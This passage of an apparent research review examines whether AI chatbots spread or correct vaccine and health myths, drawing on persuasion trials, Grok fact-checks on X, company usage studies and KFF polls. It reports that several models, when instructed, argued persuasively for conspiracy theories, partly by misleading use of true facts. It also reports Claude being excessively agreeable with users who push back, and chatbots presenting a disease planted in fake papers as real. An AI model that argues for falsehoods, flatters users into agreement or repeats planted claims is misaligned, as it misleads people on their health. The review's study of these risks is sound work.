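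Here the conversation also beat the written facts, by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The difference from the HPV trials may come from the kind of belief. A leaflet can answer the few worries that most parents share about a vaccine, but a general list of facts may miss the particular detail that made somebody suspect a plot. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that tailored conversations about election fraud also beat a simple statement that the claim was wrong, which is easier to beat than a list of facts. The autism myth probably resembles the HPV case more, since most people who believe it rely on a handful of familiar arguments. We therefore expect a chatbot to have only a small advantage over a good web page on vaccines and autism, if people read the page.

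Reducing one conspiracy belief has only a weak effect on later ones. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed their theory with the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers detected no such effect on beliefs about a church shooting. An apparent 3.3-point reduction in general conspiracy beliefs was no longer significant once they adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

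The two-month persistence found in 2024 and the fading found in Sehgal's trial don't necessarily conflict. A person who has learned why a theory is wrong may remember it, whereas someone who intends to vaccinate can still be put off by cost, time or other worries before the appointment. The HPV conversations were also shorter.

### Arguing for the false claim

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can talk people into a myth as well as out of one. They recruited 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. These participants resemble KFF's "malleable middle" more closely than the firm believers in the other experiments do.

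| Model | Change in belief when told to argue against | Change when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

On average, models that were free to lie were about as good at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. People rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote the theories, it mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims removed about two-thirds of the harm. The remaining harm came partly from true facts presented in a misleading way, a familiar technique in writing about vaccines.

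Debunking the theory had some advantages over promoting it. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False beliefs were also easy to undo, and after a second conversation that corrected the model's claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. Ordinary users who get a false answer don't have this second conversation.

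These results show what someone could do with a chatbot set up to mislead. They don't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people about vaccines, which the audits suggest is rare. But unintentional errors can still be convincing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if it gave them misinformation.

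### What people would pass on

The last of these experiments, which used Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.2, also measured sharing. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to publish it. When the models argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. The changes were much smaller when the models argued for the theory. Claude and Grok each increased the share who would publish a supporting post by about 9 points, but neither increase was statistically significant.

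Sharing also changed among people whose private belief hadn't moved toward the model's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say publicly, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot could reduce the spread of a myth by more than its effect on belief would suggest, because when someone decides not to post a myth, the reposts that would have followed don't happen either.

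The worked example assumed that a good answer stops 80% of would-be sharers. A fall of 23.9 points matches that only if about 30% of participants were ready to publish a supporting post at the start. If more were ready, the share stopped was below 80%. The posts were also imaginary, and a paid participant who has just heard several minutes of counterarguments may be more careful than the same person at home a week later.

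### Paid participants and ordinary users

Trials differ from ordinary use in ways that mostly make the chatbot look more effective. Researchers usually choose the subject, tell the model what to argue, give it the participant's reasons in advance and pay people to keep talking. An ordinary user may never bring up the myth, ask a question that assumes it is true, or leave after reading one sentence they dislike. Even with payment, about 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot in Sehgal's trial started the session but did not finish it.

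Some of these differences matter less than they seem. *Just the Facts* suggests that a model doesn't need instructions to persuade, and that a single message can produce most of the effect. But that model was still told to supply counterarguments and was given a written account of what the person believed. ChatGPT has neither when a parent types a short question. Sehgal and colleagues also note that people who choose to use a chatbot might be more motivated and talk for longer, which could make the effect larger than in a trial.

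The Chinese trial came closest to ordinary use, because parents decided whether to open the chatbot and what to ask it. At least 81% of those with access used it. They asked a median of 12 questions, most often about safety and side effects, and a typical session lasted about three minutes. But teachers had recruited these parents, and the chatbot was designed only to answer questions about the HPV vaccine.

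*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a design for testing ordinary chatbots more directly. It randomly assigned people to one of six models and asked them to use it as a discussion partner on a policy question, while control participants chatted about travel. A version on vaccines could measure how a general-purpose model changes opinions when nobody has told it which side to take, though researchers would still have to tell participants what to discuss.

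The effect may also change as people gain experience with AI. In the experiments in which chatbots argued for and against conspiracy theories, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. If people use chatbots more without trusting them more, each conversation may change beliefs less than it did in the trials.

The share of believers who ever ask a chatbot about the myth could matter more than any of this. Suppose that 36% of parents lean towards the autism myth, as in KFF's poll, and that a fifth of those who discuss it with a chatbot change their minds, close to the rates in *Just the Facts*. If a third of these parents discuss it, the share leaning towards the myth falls from 36% to about 34%. If only one in twenty does, it falls by less than half a percentage point.

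## Records of chatbots in use

The companies that run chatbots could count how many people ask whether vaccines cause autism and record what answers they get, but none appears to have published such data. Outsiders can observe real conversations most easily on X, where anyone can tag Grok in a reply to a post and get a public answer in the same thread.

### Asking Grok under a post

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the twelve weeks after X introduced this feature, from March to May 2025. They used another language model to sort the exchanges by purpose and subject. Users wanted Grok to verify something in 17.8% of the exchanges, and 8.7% were about health. If people asked for verification as often on health as on other subjects, about 2,600 exchanges in the sample were health fact-checks.

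In the sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, because somebody who asked five times that spring could easily appear in a random sample only once. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts, but a few answers under viral posts may account for most of the views.

Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer, but people requested verification a median of six hours after the post. By then, a misleading post has usually had about half of its early reposts, so even an instant answer often comes after much of the spread. Grok's answers still come well before most notes, which took a median of 21 hours to appear on the posts that eventually displayed one.

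The people who ask a chatbot about a post may not be the ones who would have shared it. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used Claude to classify whether requests from early 2026 were sincere, and Claude classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Someone who tags Grok to embarrass an anti-vaccine poster would not have reposted the claim anyway. We therefore can't use the number of requests to estimate what fraction of would-be sharers consult a chatbot, which the worked example assumed to be 30%.

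Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project participation without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, active contributors, written notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short time to base a trend on, and Indicator thinks the programme was in gentle decline anyway. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of Grok requests under a post and its chance of getting a displayed note. These findings could both be true if volunteers lost interest in the whole programme rather than specifically in posts Grok had already answered.

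Losing notes would matter because a displayed note appears directly under the post, while Grok's answer is usually further down the thread. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave about 30 answers for every post that displayed a note. If each answer had 44 views, those 30 would total about 1,300 views, and a note on one popular post could easily get more.

### Doubting claims that are true

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". They then focused on 29,294 posts that had started a thread and were still online that August. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of them.

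| | All queried posts | Posts about health and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 29,294 | 723 |
| Judged true, where Grok's verdict was true or false | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| At least one Community Note written | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Community Note displayed | 3.3% | 4.7% |

Bobek and colleagues found notes on only 5.9% of the health posts in their sample, compared with 21.7% here. Their sample covered every kind of request to Grok, including requests for jokes and pictures. It also included posts that were replies, which rarely get notes.

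About half of the posts that people doubted were therefore accurate, according to Grok. This matters for health myths because doubting a true claim can mean leaning towards a false one. For example, a parent might read a post saying that large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and suspect that it is propaganda. Confirming the post would also refute the myth that the vaccine causes autism.

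Constant debunking may also make people too sceptical. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy training reduced belief in false claims but also made accurate information seem less credible. Someone who distrusts everything online may reject miracle cures but also ignore a genuine measles warning.

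Community Notes cannot correct this kind of doubt. Volunteers can write notes saying that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent these notes from appearing under the post, however helpful other volunteers find them. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study. Professional fact-checkers also mostly choose false claims. In a collection of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations, only 8% were "true". Grok does not have this bias in what it checks, because users choose the posts.

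Grok's verdicts could still be wrong. Wack and Warren put a sample of 600 requests to Perplexity, a rival AI service that searches the web. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" ones, but two models can make the same mistake. The health figure also covers all medical posts, many of which may not have involved a myth.

Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. In the trials of conversations about conspiracy theories, belief fell much less when the model argued without evidence, so many of Grok's answers may have had less effect than those in the trials.

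### Grok and professional fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compares Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In the February 2026 version, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than they agreed with each other (64.0%). The gap almost disappeared in the September version, which Wack and Warren summarise. In that version, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with each other (59.3%). It also counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

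The 57.9% figure does not imply an error rate of about 42%. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and one called a post true and the other false in only 13.6% of cases. The remaining third were milder disagreements. Fact-checkers probably also differ mainly over whether a post is false or merely misleading.

The comparison is only loosely relevant to health because people mainly asked about politics, economics and current events, where the facts are often disputed or still emerging. We expect both fact-checkers and chatbots to agree far more often on a claim as thoroughly studied as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They might agree less about a supplement tested in only two small trials.

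Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading the AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' reactions differed by political party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Identically worded corrections about vaccines could therefore have different effects depending on whose chatbot wrote them.

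### What people ask in private

Health fact-checking requests on X are a tiny share of the health questions that chatbots receive. If 8.7% of the requests that Renault and colleagues counted concerned health, people made roughly 4,000 health requests a week. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) states that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reports that the company put the figure at 230 million in January.

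At that scale, even rare errors affect many people. Suppose one in a thousand of those 300 million asked about vaccines and autism, and ChatGPT endorsed the myth in 1% of its answers. Each week, 3,000 people would get an answer supporting the myth and 297,000 one rejecting it. Both rates are invented, because OpenAI has published figures on how many health questions people ask but not on myths.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care, and that users send nearly two million messages a week about health insurance alone. It also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, and presents this as evidence that ChatGPT fills gaps in care. But it defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, so 62.5% of conversations would fall outside them if people used ChatGPT evenly around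 the clock.

In *How people use Copilot for Health*, published by Microsoft, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 conversations with the company's chatbot from January 2026 into 12 categories. General health information made up just over 40%, and nearly one in five conversations concerned the symptoms or condition of the user or someone they cared for. In about one in seven of these personal conversations, the user was asking for someone else, such as a child or parent.

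None of the 12 categories covers myths. A question about autism and the MMR vaccine would probably count as general information, along with questions about how blood pressure tablets work. The breakdown does help show how often people ask about the subjects that chatbots handle badly, which the audits left open. Healthy eating, supplements and food safety made up 9.7% of the general information category, or about 4% of all the health conversations. Many more people asked for meal plans and nutrition advice under a separate fitness and lifestyle category. Nutrition was the weakest subject in Tiller's audit, so the poor scores there seem to concern questions that people do ask. New Year's resolutions in January may inflate the figures for diet and fitness.

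Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, the user asked what they should do. Health and wellness was the most common subject, at 27% of these, or about 10,000 conversations. The study would have counted a parent who asked whether to vaccinate a child, but it excluded requests for objective information, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

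Across all subjects, Claude was excessively agreeable in 9% of the conversations where users accepted its answers and in 18% of those where they pushed back. If health conversations follow the same pattern, a parent who argues for a myth is more likely to hear some agreement than one who only asks about it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anybody's mind or whom people would have asked instead, which are the two things we would most need to know to work out Claude's effect on the spread of a myth.

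The companies chose what to count in all of these studies, and independent researchers have had to use smaller or older collections. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, found about 11,000 English-language health conversations in two public collections of chatbot logs. They read 100 randomly chosen messages from a category for requests that fitted nowhere else. Recurring themes included questions about whether vaccines and masks are necessary or harmful. This shows that people bring such claims to chatbots, but the sample is too small to show how often.

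In the same collection, 55% of conversations were a single question and answer. Only 27% had three or more rounds, so most of these users had a shorter exchange than the participants in the conspiracy trials.

### Summaries above the search results

People also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. The audits of Google's AI Overviews found many omissions and some false statements, but the researchers chose the questions. Only Google knows how often real users have seen a health myth repeated in an overview.

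Companies may also be legally responsible for false claims in their overviews, which could affect how carefully they check them. DeVerna and colleagues report that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich told Google to stop repeating false claims its overviews had made about certain publishers. The court reasoned that Google could not rely on the protections for ordinary search results, because an overview combines and rewrites its sources into a new statement. It also rejected the argument that telling users to verify the results removes Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputations, but DeVerna and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answers about health.

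### The man who ate bromide

A 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced his salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations, and his doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. They learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain what he had done. They could not retrieve the conversation, and wrote that they would never "know with certainty what exactly the output he received was".

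DeVerna and colleagues use this case, which the doctors published in 2025, to argue that the harm from private AI answers is largely invisible. A chatbot's answer normally leaves no record outside the company. Bad advice from a doctor, by contrast, leaves an entry in the patient's chart. Reports of a dangerous drug's side effects let regulators spot a pattern that no single doctor would notice. A misleading advertisement stays visible long enough for somebody to complain.

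Users may not notice the harm either. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that a lump is harmless and she is diagnosed a year later, she may never connect the delay with the chatbot's answer. DeVerna and colleagues expect such cases to be discovered least often among people with poor access to health care, who rely on chatbots more and have fewer follow-up appointments where a doctor might catch the error.

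The argument shows that the number of reported cases is a poor guide to the amount of harm, but not that the total harm is large. Benefits also go unrecorded, probably more often. When a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, gets a good answer and vaccinates the child, no doctor writes a case report. Treating published cases and lawsuits as a representative sample will therefore make chatbots look worse than they are.

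The bromide case also isn't a health myth, since few people believe they should replace table salt with bromide, and no one has reported that the man spread the idea. The same lack of records affects myths slightly differently, because someone who comes away from a chatbot believing that vaccines cause autism has no symptoms to take to a doctor. Even a perfect system for reporting injuries would miss that person unless their child later caught measles and someone asked why the child was unvaccinated.

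### Opening the records

DeVerna and colleagues propose that users have a legal right to obtain their own health conversations, so that they can show them to a doctor. They also propose that companies collect reports of harmful answers, as drug regulators do for side effects, and disclose the problems they find themselves. Independent researchers should get continuing access to the systems people actually use, in every language those systems serve. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but the platforms have fallen well short of this requirement.

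Under some of the other proposals, companies would draw health answers only from sources vetted by professional medical societies, and social networks would label AI-generated health content and limit its spread until experts had checked it. US legislators would also extend malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance. Leaving the vetting to medical societies would have avoided one recent problem, because the American Academy of Pediatrics still rejects the autism claim while the CDC's page no longer does. But strict vetting could leave a chatbot unable to answer questions about a new rumour until a medical society had responded to it.

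The right to obtain one's own conversations would change less than it might seem, because ChatGPT already keeps past conversations in a user's account until the user deletes them. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. But doctors and researchers have no routine way to receive such records, and users have no reason to think of sending them.

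Privacy is the obvious objection to giving regulators and researchers wider access to chatbot records. People tell chatbots about symptoms, diagnoses and family problems, and many use them because they would rather not ask another person. If they thought that regulators or researchers might read their questions, some would stop asking. A parent embarrassed by doubts about vaccines might be among the first to stop, and might return to a forum where vaccine myths are popular. Medical privacy rules do not cover mainstream chatbots the way they cover a doctor's files, so a leak could also expose people to discrimination by insurers. DeVerna and colleagues accept that wider access creates risks and say that any rules must specify who can see what data, and under which protections.

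Donated conversations avoid the problem of consent, but they come only from volunteers. People who have embarrassing questions or strongly distrust medical researchers seem less likely to take part, and we most want to see their conversations about myths.

Microsoft's software removed names and other identifying details, a language model wrote a short summary of each conversation, and no researcher read the originals. The same process could count how many users raise the autism claim and how often the chatbot rejects it. Outside researchers could define the categories and test the software on invented conversations, while the company ran it and released only the totals. Researchers would still have to survey some users before and after their conversations to find out whether the answers changed what they believed or passed on.

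## Surveys of chatbot users and trends in myth belief

Pollsters can ask people what they believe about vaccines and where else they get health information, neither of which company records show. The most useful polls come from KFF, which has asked Americans about some of the same vaccine myths since June 2023. In May 2026 it found that people who often ask AI about health are more likely to believe that the measles vaccine causes autism. Yet the share of all adults who believe this has barely changed even as chatbot use has grown quickly.

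### How many people ask

In KFF's early 2026 poll, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In KFF's May poll, 20% did so at least once a week, up from 13% in June 2024.

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In May, 60% of adults said they used AI for health at least "occasionally", compared with 32% in the earlier poll. Use is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three months, so many people who answer "occasionally" probably mean once or twice. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked US adults whether they used chatbots for eight specific reasons, such as understanding lab results, and 34% reported at least one.

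Polls in other countries also used different questions. In Canada, 46% of people had used AI for medical advice in the past 12 months, according to CP24's *Are Canadians turning to AI for medical advice?* (2026). The share was 65% among people aged 18 to 34 and 26% among those 65 and older, according to the pollster's summary, Liaison Strategies' *AI in Health Care*. In the UK, King's College London reported a March 2026 survey of 2,093 adults in which 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. The British figure is lower because it excludes people who used a chatbot in addition to a doctor. It is also more relevant here, since a chatbot's effect on a myth depends on what it replaces.

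Chatbots are still a minor source of health information compared with older sources. A Pew survey from October 2025 found that 85% of US adults got health information from providers at least sometimes, 36% from social media and 22% from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. But 68% of adults told KFF they had used a search engine for health information in the past year, so many people who say they never use AI for health have probably read AI summaries above their search results.

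### Checking the answer

In a KFF survey, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice said they followed up with a professional. Many of these people would have had a symptom that needed attention anyway, so the follow-up wasn't necessarily a check on what the chatbot said. A parent who asks a chatbot about vaccines and autism may have no upcoming appointment where they could check the answer.

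King's Health Partners (2026) reported that, of the British adults who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against professional advice because of something a chatbot said, and 20% said the AI had not encouraged them to see a professional.

KFF asked more detailed questions about checking, but only of people who get health information from social media. Of these, 36% followed up with a doctor at least most of the time, 35% consulted another online source, and 21% looked at a government health agency's website. If AI users behave similarly, most usually accept or reject an answer without looking further. Checking may not help with the autism myth, because anyone who goes to the CDC's website will find the page it rewrote in November 2025.

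People have also become more confident that they can judge AI's answers. In June 2024, 56% of adults told KFF that they were not confident they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. By May 2026, the share had fallen to 44%. Confidence was higher among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among everyone else (51%). These frequent users may be more confident because they have more experience, or because they have never noticed an error.

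Trust differs even more. In the early 2026 poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. So chatbot answers, right or wrong, mostly reach people inclined to accept them.

### Weekly users and the autism myth

In its May 2026 poll, KFF asked 2,480 adults whether it was true that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". The table shows the share who answered "definitely true" or "probably true". KFF published the figures for weekly users and for people who never use each source. We estimated the middle row from those figures, the size of each group and the national total of 26%.

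| Use for health information | AI chatbots | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 35% | 37% |
| Less often | About 27% | About 29% |
| Never | 20% | 16% |

The poll included roughly 500 weekly AI users, so the true gap between them and people who never use AI for health could plausibly be from about 8 to 22 points. The gap remained significant after KFF controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education, partisanship and, according to its news release on the poll, insurance status.

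Education probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of college graduates use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people who never went to college, and graduates are less likely to believe vaccine myths. Chatbots attracting less educated people therefore can't explain the gap.

Chatbots might be misleading their users, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose weekly users would otherwise have believed the myth at the same 20% rate as people who never use AI. Suppose also that all of them asked a chatbot about it, that the chatbot accepted the claim 8.9% of the time, as the audited models did with Reddit myths, and that everyone who got such an answer believed it. Belief would then rise by only about 7 points, even if correct answers changed nobody's mind. Randomised trials are better evidence on cause, and in those trials a chatbot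 arguing against a false claim usually lowered belief in it.

People who already have doubts about vaccines may also be more likely to turn to chatbots. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 18% of adults used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about, which could include doubts that a parent doesn't want to raise with a paediatrician. False claims may also push people away from doctors. Ritchie (2026) reported that half the respondents in a Canadian survey said misinformation had made them sceptical of advice from health care providers.

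If doubters seek out chatbots, the gap could exist even though chatbots reduce belief in myths. Belief among weekly users might have fallen from 40% to 35% after they asked a chatbot. A single poll would still show it 15 points higher than among people who never ask.

Lacking a trusted doctor is one plausible reason for both doubting vaccines and asking a chatbot, but it can't explain much of the gap in myth belief between weekly AI users and people who never use AI. Among adults without a provider they trust, 39% believed the autism myth, compared with 24% of those who had one. If 30% of weekly AI users lacked a trusted provider and only 10% of people who never use AI did, the 20-point difference in access multiplied by the 15-point difference in belief would produce a gap of 3 points.

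Social media could explain more, because some people use both it and AI for health information. KFF does not list social media use among its controls for the AI result. If we take the table's figures at face value and assume that belief depends only on how often people use social media for health, at least three-quarters of weekly AI users would also have to use social media for health every week for the group to reach 35%. That is possible, but KFF describes the two audiences as demographically distinct, with AI attracting more people aged 30 to 49 and social media attracting more people with low incomes. Overlap probably accounts for only part of the gap.

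The results for other myths complicate all these explanations. Weekly social media users were more likely to believe each of the four vaccine myths in the poll. KFF reports a link between AI use and belief in the two measles myths and the claim that mRNA vaccines alter DNA, but does not report one for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus. A general distrust of vaccines among AI users should have produced a link with that claim too, as should the influence of social media if most AI users were also weekly social media users.

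### What data would tell the explanations apart

KFF could test the social media explanation with its existing survey responses by comparing weekly AI users with people who never use AI for health, only among those who use social media equally often. If the gap disappeared, chatbots would probably explain little of it.

Showing whether belief or chatbot use came first requires a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions several times. KFF draws a new sample for each poll, so its polls can't track changes in individuals. If chatbots mislead people, panel members who start using them should become more likely to believe the myth afterwards than similar members who don't. If vaccine doubters seek out chatbots, new users should have been more likely to believe the myth before they started. Something else could still cause both changes. A new baby, for example, gives a parent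 reasons to use a chatbot and to read anti-vaccine posts.

An experiment could rule that out by offering a random half of the panel a free chatbot subscription. But if the offer turned an extra 20% of people into weekly users, even a true effect of 15 points would produce a difference of only 3 points between the halves, so the experiment would need several thousand people.

Most weekly chatbot users may never have asked about vaccines. Pollsters could ask whether they had and what the chatbot answered. People misremember conversations, so it would be better if some respondents also shared theirs with the pollsters. If the gap were just as large among people who had never asked about vaccines, chatbot answers about vaccines would be unlikely to explain it.

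### Three years of polls

If chatbots were changing many people's beliefs, national figures on belief in health myths should have changed as chatbot use grew. Between June 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults who never used AI for health fell from 63% to 41%. The table gives KFF's earliest figures for each myth alongside those from May 2026.

| Myth | First poll | Definitely or probably true | Definitely false |
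|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccines cause autism | June 2023 | 24% → 26% | 32% → 33% |
| COVID-19 vaccines killed more people than the virus | June 2023 | 20% → 27% | 47% → 39% |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | March 2024 | 19% → 17% | 38% → 44% |
| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | April 2025 | 30% → 24% | 24% → 31% |

Belief in the autism myth rose by 2 points, too little to count as a change. The polls can detect changes of 7 or 8 points, and the shares of people answering "definitely false" about mRNA and COVID-19 deaths changed by that much. Those two shares moved in opposite directions while chatbot use was growing, so chatbots can't have had a large, uniform effect on vaccine myths.

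Belief in the mRNA claim fell, though KFF had found a link between AI use and believing it, while belief in the claim about COVID-19 deaths rose, though KFF reported no such link. We would expect the reverse if the link came from chatbots misleading people. Most of the rise had happened by January 2025, when 26% believed the claim about deaths. These trends are weak evidence, because news coverage and politics changed over the same period. The share of people who had heard the mRNA claim fell from 45% to 36% in a year, and people may have become more confident that it was false because fewer of its promoters were talking about it.

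Smaller effects could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that AI caused the whole 15-point gap in belief in the autism myth between weekly users and people who never use it. Weekly users are 20% of adults, so national prevalence would be higher by:

0.20 × 15 = 3 points

Each KFF poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is roughly 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). Even on the most pessimistic reading of the gap for weekly users, the change would therefore be too small to detect reliably. The observed rise from 24% to 26% is compatible with a 3-point increase, no change, or a small decrease. To detect a 3-point change with reasonable confidence, KFF would need about 7,500 people in each poll, three times its May 2026 sample.

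We get a larger estimate of AI's effect if we also attribute the higher belief among lighter users to AI. If everyone believed the myth at the 20% rate of people who never use AI for health, national prevalence would be 6 points lower. A 6-point rise since June 2023 is just outside the range consistent with the polls, so the polls are evidence against this extreme estimate, provided that few people were using chatbots for health in mid-2023.

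A flat trend also can't show what would have happened without chatbots. Over these three years, a health secretary amplified false claims about measles, and the CDC withdrew its plain statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Both could have raised belief in the myth while chatbots and news coverage of measles outbreaks lowered it, or chatbots may have had no effect.

### People who answer "probably"

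Few Americans are certain that any of these myths is true. In *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think*, Altman (2026) calls committed believers "only a sliver of the public". In May 2026, 4% of adults said the autism claim was definitely true, 22% said probably true, 39% said probably false and 33% said definitely false.

People who answer "probably" are the most open to change because they have already admitted that they might be wrong. Someone who is certain must first admit this, and may have told friends about the belief or refused a vaccine because of it. A slightly better argument is enough to move a person from thinking the claim is probably true to thinking it is probably false, which takes them out of the group that leans towards the myth.

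Moving from "probably false" to "probably true" raises myth prevalence, and more people could make that move than the reverse. If one in ten of those who answered "probably true" switched sides, prevalence would fall by 2.2 points, whereas the same share of those who answered "probably false" would raise it by 3.9 points. A chatbot that reached both groups equally would have to win over people in the first group nearly 1.8 times as often as it misled people in the second to leave prevalence unchanged. The audits suggest that chatbots reject this myth far more than 1.8 times as often as they endorse it, though they may not do so for less familiar claims.

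Across all four myths, KFF found that 31% of adults belong to a "mixed middle", who call some of the myths true and others false and are unsure about at least half of them. The share was 45% among parents who had skipped or delayed a child's vaccines. People who use AI for health at least occasionally were somewhat more likely to be in the mixed middle than people who never do, as we would expect if being unsure leads people to ask AI.

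Some of the "probably" answers may be guesses rather than beliefs. A third of adults said they had never heard or read that MMR vaccines cause autism, yet only 2% did not say whether it was true. KFF offered no "don't know" option in the online questionnaire, so people who had never thought about the claim had to guess or skip the question. A chatbot could easily change the answers of people who guessed, but so could the next post they read. They also have little reason to ask a chatbot about a claim they have only just encountered in a survey.

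## How false health claims get from the web into chatbots

A false health claim on a web page can reach a chatbot's users through the model's training or through retrieval. The best-documented example is bixonimania, an eye condition that doesn't exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it in 2024 to show her students where language models get their information.

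### An invented disease

Osmanovic Thunström's team introduced the name "bixonimania" in a blog post on 16 March 2024. The made-up disease supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. On 26 April and 6 May, the team posted two papers about it on a preprint server, a site for studies that other experts have not yet reviewed. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she invented a university and a researcher because AI systems rank universities and researchers highly as sources.

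Anybody who read the papers would have noticed they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its "advanced trickery". It gives "blue" light a wavelength range of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. It also assigns people to skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI.

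Chatbots soon presented the condition as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it a rare condition on 13 April 2024, according to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*. In the same month, Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted it. Perplexity gave figures for how common it was.

The claim then entered the medical literature. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Patients with more severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens, and the paper cited bixonimania as an "emerging form" of the problem linked to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made chatbots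 treat the disease as more credible, which is plausible but untested.

Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to the journal *Nature* as probably a made-up or fringe label, then described it as real a few days later. *Cureus* retracted the dark circles paper on 30 March, after *Nature* had asked about it. *Nature* published an article on the experiment on 7 April. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second fake paper (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots then began to describe the disease as fake.

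### Retrieval, training or a guess

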